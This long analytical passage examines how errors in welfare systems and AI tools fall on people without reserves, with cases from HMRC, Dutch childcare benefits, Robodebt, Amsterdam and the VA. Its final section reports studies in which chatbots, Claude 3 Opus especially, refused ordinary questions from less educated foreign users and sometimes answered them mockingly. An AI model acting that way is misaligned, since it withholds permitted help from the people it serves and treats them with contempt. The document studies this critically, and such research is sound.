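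Whether different thresholds are legal also depends on the trait. Hellman says that when an American public body sets different thresholds by race, courts apply "strict scrutiny", their most demanding test, and she thinks such a policy would be unlikely to survive it. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious university admissions makes such a policy even harder to defend. Hellman says developers are free to set different thresholds for traits the law does not protect, and American constitutional law does not treat income as a protected trait. But an agency that deliberately chose income as a proxy for race could still be breaking the law.

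She also thinks the law may allow software to use race to decide which facts are relevant. If unstable housing predicted reoffending for white defendants but not for Black ones, the software could consider housing only for white defendants. This would make the predictions more accurate without changing the threshold, but it would not address errors that hurt some people more than others.

### Measuring dependence

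A welfare office knows a household's income, but it may know little about its savings, whether relatives could help, or whether its landlord would accept late rent. Asking about all this would be intrusive and burden the claimants the office wants to protect. Some would also have a reason to hide their savings.

A rough estimate of the harm is enough to set the threshold. If *b* is 1 and the harm of a wrong stop is between 3 and 6, the threshold lies between 0.75 and 0.86. In group B, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.77 prevents 475 wrong stops, and raising it further to 0.85 would prevent 20 more. Most of the benefit comes from recognising that the harm is several times *b*.

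When the office can't tell which group a household belongs to, it can use the average harm. If the household is equally likely to be in group A or group C, the average is 2.9 and the threshold is 0.75. Treating missing information as a sign that the household has plenty of money would be much riskier, since people with irregular work and no bank account probably leave the fewest records.

### Who pays for leniency

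The higher thresholds let 1,330 more ineligible households in B and C keep their payments, at a cost of 399,000 a month. They also prevent 970 wrong stops, so preventing each one costs about 411, more than the 300 the family would have lost. The formula already counts this cost, but it assumes the cost falls on people as well off as group A.

Suppose instead that the budget is fixed, and every payment to an ineligible household means that another household in group C loses a payment. Then *b* is 4.8, and the utilitarian thresholds become 0.17 for A, 0.41 for B and 0.50 for C. The office should still demand more certainty in C than in A, but it should do so by being stricter with A. The objection therefore changes how lenient the office should be, but it doesn't show that everyone should have the same threshold.

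Hellman rejects a related way of offsetting harm, proposed by the law professor Aziz Huq. He argues that anyone judging crime-prediction software fairly should consider whether it does more good than harm to a minority group as a whole, including members who might otherwise become victims of crime. Hellman replies with the example of an exam that wrongly gives many well-prepared men low grades. Less prepared men who did not take the exam then face weaker competition for jobs, but this does not make it fair to the men who did. She is right that a benefit to someone else doesn't answer the wronged person's complaint. But the office cannot ignore other people when it sets a threshold, because a family that loses its payment in a budget cut has a complaint too.

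The harm to others may also be smaller than it looks. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) challenge the claim that fairer predictions of crime put the public at risk. That claim usually relies on measuring accuracy by who is arrested again, and arrests depend on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes. Using the COMPAS data, they conclude that fairness constraints need not reduce the kind of accuracy that matters. A welfare office would have a similar problem if its records classed everyone who failed to answer a letter as ineligible. It would overestimate how much it saved by stopping benefits, particularly among people who had moved or couldn't read the letter.

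Decisions can also change the people they affect. A loan may pay for training that leads to a better job, or it may leave the borrower in debt. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) count a lender's costs separately from its applicants' costs and examine what happens when the applicants return. Among policies that initially look like reasonable compromises, a fairer one can turn out better for one side and no worse for the other. If fairness means reducing the worse-off group's costs, this happens when disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point later cost the lender less if they get the loan than if they are refused. In an analysis of American credit scores, policies that gave fairness little weight turned out worse for one side and no better for the other when the lender counted only the results of loans it made.

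A lender's gains do not always mean that applicants are doing better. Valdrighi and colleagues show that when the lender's costs come from counting wrong decisions, they can fall because applicants have become less able to repay. Their main model also treats every refusal, or every wrong refusal, as equally harmful, although some applicants are hurt more than others. The welfare office needs to look beyond this month's budget, because a wrongly stopped payment that leads to an eviction may later bring a much more expensive claim for emergency housing.

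### Who should set the weights

Narayanan objects to letting designers make these choices. Engineers in a public agency have no proper authority to decide how much a poor family's loss matters, and they may choose whatever is easiest to program. He cites the allocation of donated organs, where the move to algorithms put utilitarian aims ahead of others with little public debate. He thinks such questions should be decided through democratic politics, and that even a brilliant philosophical argument for a fairness rule will meet fierce resistance if the public dislikes the result.

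He seems right about authority, but a designer cannot avoid the question by leaving the weights out, because any threshold *t* implies that a wrong stop does *t*/(1 − *t*) times as much harm as a right one does good. A threshold of 0.60 implies a ratio of 1.5, and a threshold of 0.50 implies that the harm and the good are equal. The designer can at least calculate the ratio and publish it, so that the public can object.

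Asking a parliament to vote on the number 4.8 would not work well either. Narayanan draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials can't rank their values in the abstract and discover them only by choosing between particular policies. Analysts could therefore show elected officials the effects of several thresholds, including how many eligible families in each group would lose their payments and how much money would go to ineligible ones. Once the officials had chosen a threshold, the analysts could tell them what weights it implied.

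A vote would make the choice more legitimate but wouldn't guarantee a good one. Dependent households are often few and poorly organised, and Narayanan notes that redistributive policies remain broadly unpopular in the United States. If a majority chose 0.50 for everyone, the office might have to comply, but a wrong stop would still hurt group C more. Claimants would then depend more on rights that a manager trying to save money can't remove, such as a right to appeal.

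### Making each error less harmful

The office can also reduce *c*. The most direct way is to keep paying until a caseworker has shown that a household is ineligible, and to use the software only to choose which cases to review. Suppose the office did this for all 1,250 households in group C with scores above 0.50, and the reviews took a month and reached the right answer. It would find 750 ineligible households and wrongly stop no payments. The extra month of payments to those 750 would cost 225,000, some of which the office might recover, and the reviews would cost another 50,000 at 40 a case. A threshold of 0.83 without reviews would catch only 45 ineligible households, and the 955 it missed would cost 286,500 every month. Reviews would be kinder to households and, after the first month, cheaper, provided the office had enough caseworkers.

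Hardship payments work faster than most reviews. If the office pays 200 within days to anyone in group C whose payment has stopped, an eligible household lives on 650 instead of 450. Its loss of well-being falls from 0.51 to 0.14, which does as much good across the group as cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 1.4%. If the office can later recover the 200 from ineligible households, group C's threshold falls from 0.83 to 0.58, and the software can catch many more of them. If it can't, correctly stopping a payment saves only 100 and the threshold falls only to 0.80, so the office has little reason to flag more households, though the hardship payment still protects families.

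A fast appeal helps only those who use it. If half the wrongly stopped households in C appeal and get their money back within days, the group's average loss falls by about half, but the other households lose as much as before. Those others probably include people who did not understand the letter or were afraid to argue. An automatic hardship payment would reach them too. According to Narayanan, companies and agencies resist such protections because the protections require staff, and saving on staff was a large part of why they automated. He describes a pattern in which vendors promise full automation and then, when errors appear, point to fine print requiring a human to make the final decision.

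Hedden gives a more general reason to consider remedies outside the algorithm. A city that charges drivers to enter the centre at rush hour could exempt poor commuters, but it might do better to charge everyone and cut taxes for low earners, which would reduce both traffic and inequality. Similarly, the welfare office could keep one threshold and fund generous hardship payments. If it can't get the money, adjusting the thresholds may be the best option.

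Changing the consequences of a decision can also make things worse for the people who most need protection. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, treat the stakes of a decision, such as the size of a fine or benefit, as something an institution can choose. In their model, people comply with a rule if the value of a favourable decision, multiplied by how much complying raises their chance of getting one, is at least as large as the burden of complying. Because people respond to the stakes, an institution can set them so that two groups comply at the same rate. It can then give both groups equal error rates and equally reliable favourable decisions.

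For example, suppose the burden of complying averages 0 in one group and 1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, and complying raises the chance of a favourable decision by 50 percentage points. If that decision is worth 2 to both groups, 84% of the first group and 50% of the second will comply. Raising its value to 4 for the second group brings both to 84%. But the group that finds it harder to comply now has twice as much to lose from a wrong decision. This may be acceptable if the extra 2 is a reward, but would be cruel if it were a harsher penalty. Penn and Patty do not recommend the arrangement, but they prove that when one group's burdens are higher throughout, giving the groups different stakes is the only way to meet both statistical standards.

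They also mention penalties that rise with income, which can reduce the harm to poorer people. During a review, the welfare office could hold back a tenth of each household's income instead of the whole payment, or 300 in group A, 100 in B and 75 in C. Each household would then lose the same amount of well-being, as measured by the logarithm of income.

Sandra Mayson proposes a larger change, in which courts would respond to a high risk score with support instead of jail. Hellman agrees that false positives would then matter less, but she expects considerable practical and political obstacles. Until courts make such a change, defendants depend mostly on the threshold for protection, since no later payment can give back days wrongly spent in jail.

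## Where errors fall in public benefits systems

Between August and October 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the United Kingdom's tax authority, suspended Child Benefit for 23,794 families because travel records suggested that they had moved abroad. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the country's public spending watchdog, reports that by April 2026 HMRC had confirmed 59% of the families as eligible and 38% as ineligible. The rest were still waiting for a final decision.

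HMRC used automated data matching, not machine learning. It gave claimants' details to the Home Office, which compared them with airline passenger data and sent back the names of people who appeared to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. Airlines collect these data before departure, so a family that cancelled a holiday could appear to have left. A family could also appear never to have returned if they flew out and came home by ferry.

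HMRC knew about these gaps. In a 2024 pilot, its staff first checked whether each claimant still had a job with a British employer, and dropped 12% of the matches because the claimant did. For the full rollout, HMRC used temporary staff, decided the check was too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. The matching also went back five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only later. Some claims were for children born after their parents had supposedly moved abroad. Of the families that lost their payments, 39% turned out to be eligible in the pilot and 59% in the rollout. HMRC says its staff, not an automated system, decided to suspend each payment. But without the employment check, the staff had little evidence besides the match.

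The 59% comes to about 14,000 families. About 6.9 million families receive Child Benefit, so HMRC wrongly suspended payments to only about 0.2% of them, even though it was wrong about most of the families it flagged. The 0.2% understates the error rate because HMRC had not screened every family. About 2% of the records in the pilot produced a match, and HMRC says the rate was similar in the rollout. This implies that HMRC screened roughly 1.2 million families and wrongly suspended payments to a little over 1% of them.

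The 59% is uncertain too. HMRC ended payments to families that did not reply, so some of those it counts as ineligible may have missed the letter or given up. But it later let people confirm their eligibility by phone, without sending documents, so some ineligible families may have been counted as eligible.

HMRC estimates that the exercise saved £60 million, or about £4,200 for each family whose payments it wrongly suspended. Child Benefit loses around £270 million a year to fraud and error, and claimants who move abroad without saying so are one of the main causes. HMRC could have made nearly all of the saving by asking first and suspending later, although the exercise looks easy to justify in aggregate because the eligible families got their money back. If the typical family received about £195 a month, the rate for two children, a month's notice to the ineligible families would have cost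 about £1.8 million, some of it recoverable, whereas suspending at once withheld about £2.8 million a month from eligible families.

HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), wrote to Parliament's Treasury Committee on 2 September 2026, agreeing that HMRC had made errors and promising to carry out all the audit office's recommendations. He reported that by late July HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 families as eligible and 9,300 as ineligible. Since March 2026 families have had a month to reply before they lose any money, and the employment check is back at the start of the process. Almost half of the roughly 650 cases closed under this new process were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. Marks expects the savings to fall short of the £350 million that the government forecast in 2024.

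### Who bore the Child Benefit errors

To find out whether a system like this is harder on people without reserves, an auditor would need to know whether it makes mistakes about them more often, whether each mistake harms them more, and whether they wait longer for a correction. Official reviews usually include some information on frequency and delay but very little on how much harm the mistakes do.

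The clearest difference in error rates was in Northern Ireland, where people often fly out of the UK and return through Dublin and across the land border. By Marks's figures, 744 of the 826 families whose payments were suspended there (90%) were eligible, compared with about 60% elsewhere. Northern Ireland has roughly 3% of the UK's population but had 5% of the wrongful suspensions. HMRC has published no similar breakdown by income, ethnicity or nationality. It noted in its assessment before the rollout that women, ethnic minorities and foreign nationals are over-represented among claimants. People with relatives abroad presumably take more long trips, so a difference by nationality would not be surprising.

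Nobody measured whether the errors harmed some families more than others. Child Benefit reaches families of almost every income, and a family with two children gets the same £45 a week whether the parents earn £50,000 or nothing. The losses in well-being must therefore have varied a great deal, as they do between groups A and C. Before the rollout, HMRC expected eligible families to face a small administrative burden, but some of them told journalists about sudden losses of income, repayment demands and the strain of proving that they had never left the country.

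HMRC points to the low number of complaints and the small amount of compensation, but these are weak evidence that little harm occurred. By April 2026 it had paid 51 claimants £3,200 in total, about £63 each. Claimants had to show financial loss or distress to get anything, and most payments followed complaints, which people who are exhausted or afraid of officials are less likely to make. HMRC also handled more than 22,500 calls about the 23,794 cases.

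The evidence on delay is somewhat better, although HMRC could not tell the auditors how long an average family waited. HMRC had settled 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, which left about 1,000 eligible families waiting into the new year. The fastest remedy was a simplified employment check, after which HMRC automatically restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. That check could help only people paid a wage by a British employer. Parents who were self-employed or out of work had to phone or send evidence. Anyone whose trip was to the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, while other travellers received a six-page letter. HMRC believes most of the families received the longer letter, but it could not get the number from its records.

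Correction may therefore have been slowest for some of the families with the least to live on while they waited. HMRC could probably check this, since it also holds Britain's income tax records.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare, which covers nearly the whole bill for those on the lowest incomes. From about 2005 to 2019 it wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. Often a parent had left out a signature or failed to pay a small part of her own share, and the authority demanded the whole year's benefit back. Over several years, these demands could add up to tens of thousands of euros.

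Software was one of the causes. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a self-learning model that scored applications for risk and sent those with the highest scores to officials for review. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The officials received no explanation of the scores, so they could not easily tell whether a score was based on anything relevant. But people working without the model caused much of the harm. Fraud teams investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped their clients' payments as a group. The national ombudsman's 2017 report covered 232 families affected by one such investigation. A more accurate model would not have saved those families or changed the rule that a small mistake cost a whole year's benefit.

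Using citizenship as an input made foreign parents more likely to face a review than Dutch parents with otherwise similar applications. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021. The newspaper *Trouw* reported the same year that the model had also singled out people with low incomes. Neither finding gives a false positive rate, which would require knowing how many innocent parents in each group the model had scored.

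Each error probably cost poorer parents more, because families with lower incomes received a larger benefit and so faced a larger demand for repayment. In the welfare office example every household loses 300, but here the poorest could lose the most money as well as the most well-being. The tax authority also refused affordable payment plans to parents it had labelled deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, and these plans matter most to people who can't pay at once.

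The later effects of the debts are harder to establish. More than a thousand children of affected parents had been placed in care, and many people came to believe that the scandal was the cause. In 2022, Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with similar unaffected ones. It found that the affected families had more contact with child protection than average, but no sign that the scandal had raised the risk. This does not rule out such an effect in individual families, but it shows how easily an auditor could blame an error for hardship that a family already faced, especially when errors fall on people who were struggling beforehand.

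Nearly everyone affected waited years for a correction. Officials believed with some reason that the law required full repayment, since the country's highest administrative court upheld that reading until October 2019. Politicians had also demanded a harder line after a gang was found to have claimed benefits for people brought briefly from Bulgaria. A parliamentary inquiry called the result an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. It offered each victim at least €30,000. By 2025 it had recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims and was still working through claims for further losses.

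### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple division to calculate debts. The welfare agency took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. If the average was higher than the reported income, the agency asked for an explanation. If it didn't receive a satisfactory one, it treated the average as the person's actual income and demanded repayment.

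Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and honestly reports no income for the other half. Her yearly income is $13,000, which averages $500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, an agency that relies on this average will conclude that it overpaid her by $200 in each of the 13 fortnights she was out of work, and that she owes $2,600. Someone who earned $500 every fortnight and reported it would owe nothing.

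Because the scheme averaged earnings, its errors fell on people whose earnings were uneven, such as casual workers, students with summer jobs and people who had been ill. Averaging could not produce an error for someone with a steady wage. An audit by sex or ethnicity might have found only modest gaps, because the errors depended on how much a person's earnings varied during the year.

When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful demands at about A$1.76 billion, made against some 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid a total of A$751 million. Correcting the figures for debts several years old meant finding payslips from employers who might no longer exist, though the government argued that people had every chance to do so. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also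 reported that the scheme had cost A$971 million and saved about A$406 million, although the government had defended it as a way to protect public money.

The commission heard from many people whom the debts had harmed, including two mothers whose sons had killed themselves. Their evidence shows how grave the losses could be. But witnesses are not a random sample, and their testimony can't show how much more a false debt harmed people without savings than people with them.

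Whether claimants could contest a debt affected whether the error was corrected. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals repeatedly ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The agency did not challenge these rulings in a higher court, where a loss would have bound it in every case. Claimants who appealed could escape their debts, but the agency kept using the same method against everyone else. It stopped only in November 2019, when the government conceded a test case, and most refunds came in 2020 or later. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

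### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

*Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes how officials in Amsterdam, after the childcare scandal, tried to build a model without the same faults. The model, Smart Check, scored new welfare applications and flagged some for a closer look. The city chose a type of model whose reasoning people could inspect, gave it 15 facts about each applicant, and left out nationality and sex. Officials hoped to reduce needless investigations and to catch mistakes before they turned into debts for the applicant.

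The first version, trained on about 3,400 earlier investigations, flagged innocent applicants more often if they were not Dutch. This happened even though the model did not use nationality, since other facts can stand in for it. The developers gave some of the past cases more weight in training, which largely removed the gap in their tests. In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications, and this time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did without being better at finding the right ones, and the city abandoned it that November.

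Some of the new gap could be chance, because only a few of the 1,600 applications would be wrongly flagged in any one group. But the model's error rates, nearly equal across groups on old cases, did not stay that way on new ones, and an agency that tested only once would not have known. Amsterdam deserves credit for running the trial and for stopping.

Its tests compared how often the model wrongly flagged people in different groups. They did not measure how much an investigation harms an applicant who has no money while she waits for her first payment, compared with one who can borrow from her parents. The welfare recipients' representatives whom the city consulted objected to the whole project, partly because they doubted that people on welfare should be under this kind of suspicion at all. Adjusting the error rates could not have answered that objection. Because the city never put the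 model into regular use, there is no evidence about how quickly the city would have corrected the model's mistakes.

### Veterans' claims in the United States

Automation can harm people by overlooking evidence as well as by raising suspicion. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) compensates veterans disabled by their service. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reported in November that VA employees blame an automated tool for mistakes that can delay benefits or lead to refusals. In August, *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) had described denials, inaccurate decisions and long appeals that left veterans without benefits.

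One of VA's main tools is Automated Decision Support, which searches a veteran's file and federal records and produces a summary for the employee who decides the claim. VA's inspector general found in 2023 that the tool missed relevant information and failed to recognise duplicates, according to The War Horse, a news outlet that covers the military. VA says it has since improved the tool, and the inspector general accepted its progress in December 2025. A former employee still called the tool "hit or miss" and said he often had to find what it had overlooked. Robert Orifici, a VA official quoted by U.S. Medicine, told Congress that a trained employee decides every disability claim. That is a safeguard, but it works less well if a busy employee trusts a summary that omits the crucial medical report.

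The time saved is a strong argument in VA's favour. According to The War Horse, the average wait fell from about five months at the beginning of 2025 to under three, and the number of claims pending for more than 125 days fell by over 70%. For a veteran with no savings, getting the first payment two months earlier may matter more than a small improvement in accuracy. Congressman Tim Kennedy objected at an April 2026 hearing that "Speed does not equal success" (Government Executive, *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing*, 2026). Whether the faster decisions are worth it depends on how many veterans get a wrong one and then spend years putting it right.

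VA also says its accuracy has improved. GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* reports that an official, Margarita Devlin, credited AI tools with raising it to 93.95%, the highest in two years. That figure, from before Hogan's story, is the share of individual medical issues handled correctly, for which The War Horse found that VA's target is 98%. The War Horse also found that VA handled only 84% of whole claims correctly. If mistakes are independent, a 94% accuracy rate per issue would produce roughly that result for claims covering three conditions, because 0.94³ is 0.83. A veteran with one condition would have a 6% chance of at least one mistake, and a veteran with eight would have a 39% chance. Errors would then be most common among veterans with the most conditions, even if VA handled every condition equally accurately.

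These figures cover all claims, not only those where software played a part. Accuracy was about 97% in early 2022 and fell after VA hired 10,000 new employees, who needed time to learn the job. Long mandatory overtime may also have contributed. So we can't tell from the published figures how many mistakes automation caused or prevented. The figures also include mistakes in the veteran's favour.

None of the reporting compares how wrong refusals affect veterans with and without other income, but it does include individual stories of delay. John Cordle, a retired naval officer, claimed for sleep apnoea and another condition in 2022 and was refused three times before an appeals board approved his claim in late 2025, adding $1,400 a month. Nothing suggests that software caused the refusals, but a veteran who depended on that money would have been in serious trouble long before the board reached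 his case. Devlin says about 11% of decisions lead to an appeal and that this rate has stayed steady, but it would also stay steady if many veterans with wrong decisions never appealed.

VA has fully automated one kind of decision. When a veteran dies because of an illness or injury from military service, the surviving family may receive a monthly payment. A rule-based system reads the death certificate and the application, and if every condition is met, it grants the benefit and writes the letter without human involvement. Claims it can't grant go to an employee, so the software never denies a claim itself.

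The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined about 8,100 automated decisions from 2023 and 2024. Nearly all had some legal or procedural defect, but in most cases the evidence supported the grant. At least 2% led to improper payments, totalling at least $2.7 million. Those mistakes mostly cost taxpayers money rather than depriving widows of income, so the burden of this design's errors falls mainly on a budget that can absorb them. Scott Hope of Disabled American Veterans told Task & Purpose that he supports this kind of automation as long as people check it well enough to spot errors.

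The defects in the letters can still harm families. Many letters left out findings in the family's favour, which the law requires VA to list and which later officials normally have to accept. A family that has to defend its benefit years later may need those findings. Congress also said in 2022 that claims should not be automated from end to end, and the inspector general found that VA's plan had not fully explained to Congress that this system works that way.

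### Choosing Universal Credit claims for review

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people with low incomes. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that DWP was testing a model to pick out claims for review. DWP says its staff will make every decision. Researchers have warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants. A review can help the claimant, because it may find that they are receiving too little (Welfare Benefits Unit, *Targeted Case Review*).

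A month earlier the MP Ben Spencer had asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals proved justified, and how the results differed between protected groups. In the published exchange, Spencer and Greenwood's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the government replied that DWP does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no results for any group. The answer is compatible with the test because a review of whether a payment is correct is not a fraud investigation, although a claimant under review may still have to produce months of bank statements.

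DWP already had a model to flag risky requests for advances, which are loans to people who have very little to fall back on while they wait for their first Universal Credit payment. An internal analysis from February 2024, which the *Guardian* reported that December, found statistically significant differences in the model's results by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP judged that the differences raised no immediate concern about unfair treatment, because staff look at every request before refusing it. Such differences are a reason to check whether the model makes more errors for some groups than others, though they may only reflect different base rates of false claims.

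The gains from that model were modest. DWP told a parliamentary committee that over three years it had directly saved less than £5 million by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected, or at most about £700 a request. DWP credits its wider controls with preventing much more fraud, and it plans to save £14.6 billion from its work on fraud, error and debt by 2030–31. But if even a small share of the 7,000 rejections were mistakes, the people affected went without money in weeks when they needed a loan to get by.

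In a 2025 report, MPs asked DWP to share its fairness results, in confidence if necessary. Shortly before the report came out, DWP's most senior official had told a committee hearing that publishing too much could help fraudsters, according to The Stack. That risk is a sensible reason to keep the model's inputs secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold error rates, because knowing that a model wrongly flags, say, 4% of disabled claimants would not help anyone deceive it.

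Evidence on how reviews harm claimants is still mostly anecdotal. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman* (2026), a woman with a history of suicidal thoughts blames repeated reviews of her claim for destroying her life. Her account suggests that a review can do serious harm before anyone stops a payment, and an audit that counted only wrongly stopped payments would miss that harm. It doesn't establish that a model selected her for review, or how common such experiences are.

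DWP is unusually well placed to find out more because Universal Credit claimants have to declare their savings, which normally can't exceed £16,000. It therefore knows roughly how long each household could manage without a payment. For claimants with and without savings, it could publish how often a review found nothing wrong, how often staff stopped a payment by mistake, and how many weeks claimants waited to get the money back.

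## Where errors fall in language models and medical AI

A company that runs a chatbot usually knows nothing about a user's savings or schooling, so researchers comparing its errors between groups have mostly had to invent the users. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) did this with the language models GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3 8B. They put a short user biography before each multiple-choice question and compared the answers with those the models gave without one. They used 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams.

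One of the invented users, Dr Sharon Williams, is a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate. Another, Alexei, explains in broken English that he comes from a small Russian village and had little schooling. All three models answered the misconceptions questions significantly less accurately for less educated and non-native users than when given no biography. A further test used pairs of biographies that were almost identical except for the user's education. The table gives the percentage of science questions each model answered correctly.

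| | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 96.2 | 88.7 | 95.6 |
| Educated American | 95.4 | 67.4 | 94.1 |
| Less educated American | 96.2 | 74.3 | 91.7 |
| Educated Iranian | 96.0 | 77.0 | 94.8 |
| Less educated Iranian | 95.4 | 66.0 | 69.3 |

Claude failed to give the right answer 31% of the time when the biography described a less educated Iranian, seven times as often as with no biography. GPT-4's results hardly changed. Llama did much worse with any biography, even an educated American's, so irrelevant text seems a more likely cause than bias against people with little schooling. The most striking evidence of unequal treatment therefore comes from one model, Claude.

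Some of Claude's failures were refusals. Across both question sets, it declined to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions that came without a user biography. It refused less educated Americans 3.0% of the time and educated foreigners 3.8%, so only the combination made a large difference. It would not tell one less educated foreign user when in the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, although it answered correctly for everyone else. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of those to less educated users and under 1% of those to educated ones.

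Some of these replies suggest another explanation, that the model was playing the person in the biography. Asked about a type of egg, Claude replied in a thick rural accent that its own schooling had mostly covered reading, writing and arithmetic. The prompt was just a biography followed by a question, and didn't specify who was speaking. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also accept that their biographies were caricatures that may have exaggerated the results. The experiment shows that some 2024 models could give worse answers to people described as foreign and less educated, but not how often real people with little schooling got such answers.

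### Newer models and real conversations

Most later experiments have changed the test rather than repeated it, and their results are mixed. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) asked two newer models to complete sentences about politics, religion, race and gender, and collected over 24,000 responses. Gemma 3 12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who called himself a Black man than one who called himself a white man. When the request was in African American or Singaporean English and did not mention race, refusals almost disappeared. The other model, Qwen3-VL 8B, never refused. About 98% of the refusals were mild, such as a request for the full text, so the user usually lost a little time and could try again.

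Biographies also affect more powerful models. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) found that some of them, including Claude Opus 4.5, refused more often when one was added. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) found that four models gave more complex explanations of mathematics and science to students described as rich than to those described as poor. In one comparison, on questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, the gap was 0.43 of a school grade. A simpler explanation can still be correct, and some students may prefer it, but a student competing for a university place may need the more complex one.

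In all these experiments, researchers told the model who the user was. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) instead used more than 34,000 real conversations with people who had reported facts about themselves such as age and education. The researchers added a question about pay, benefits, law, politics or health to the end of each conversation and recorded three models' answers. Many differences between groups were statistically significant but tiny. The salaries a model recommended to the two furthest-apart groups differed by $360 on average and $571 at most. On the other subjects, the models answered at most about 2.5 questions in 50 differently. Differences by education were among the smallest.

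One reason may be that models can't easily tell how educated someone is. When Neplenbroek and colleagues asked a more powerful model, Kimi K2.6, to guess users' education from a conversation, it did no better than chance. What people had talked about affected the answers far more than who they were. Recommended salaries could differ by up to $20,000 from one conversation to another, a large and arbitrary effect on individuals that mostly evens out between groups.

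This is good evidence that the 2024 result overstates what happens in ordinary use. But Neplenbroek and colleagues measured differences in advice without checking which advice was right, and they gave each model only one conversation. A chatbot that can draw on a user's earlier conversations may have much more information about her, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues warned when ChatGPT gained a memory feature.

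The finding about non-native speakers has held up better. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) produced English versions of real requests for writing help at different levels of fluency, and gave 5,000 of them to 34 models. They rated each request on a four-point scale for qualities such as spelling and organisation. A one-point improvement in one of these qualities was associated with a reply 0.04 to 0.14 points better out of five, while a model ten times as large gave replies about 0.21 points better. The models rarely copied spelling mistakes, but they copied poor organisation and a narrow vocabulary, so people who used them to make up for weak English got replies with some of the same weaknesses.

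Some of this gap may come from the method. Another model scored the replies, and its scores correlated only moderately with those of human readers (0.55). Some of the less fluent versions may also have lost part of the original meaning. Users could ask again, but that takes time and they have to notice that the first reply was poor.

### How patients write

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in nine ways that left the medical facts unchanged. They added typing errors and extra spaces to imitate people with limited English or little experience of computers, and emotional or uncertain language to imitate dramatic or anxious patients. They then used four models, including GPT-4, to decide whether each patient should manage at home, come in for a visit, or receive a test or other resource.

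Emotional language changed the models' advice about managing at home in about 13% of cases, and typing errors changed it in about 7%. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the overall result as a 7 to 9% increase in advice to manage at home, but in the paper that figure appears to cover changes in either direction. Gourabathina and colleagues separately report the rate of changes toward less care. For managing at home, this rate rose by 6.5 percentage points with emotional language and by only 1 point with typing errors, and the 1-point rise could be chance. The models wrongly advised less care in an extra 5.9% of cases with emotional language and 1.8% with typing errors. With extra spaces, they also made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

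*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment by some of the same researchers, compares ten physicians with five models on medical cases, some rewritten in a different tone or with the patient's sex changed or removed. On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of doctors 91.7% of the time, slightly more than individual doctors did (90.5%). When the patient's language was emotional, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points. Because a rewrite might have accidentally changed the medical picture, the researchers also separately analyzed the cases where the doctors' majority view stayed the same. In those cases, the doctors' accuracy rose by 0.8 points on average, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2. The accuracy of MedGemma, a medical model that was the least accurate on the original cases, fell by only 1.3 points.

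The two experiments found errors in opposite directions. In the first, altered messages led to less care. In the second, most models recommended more care than patients needed, and altering the messages often made this worse. The direction matters a great deal for dependent patients, but an accuracy score counts an error in either direction the same. Someone whose clinic is two hours away loses a day's pay if a chatbot sends her there unnecessarily, whereas if it wrongly tells her to stay at home, she may have nobody else to correct it.

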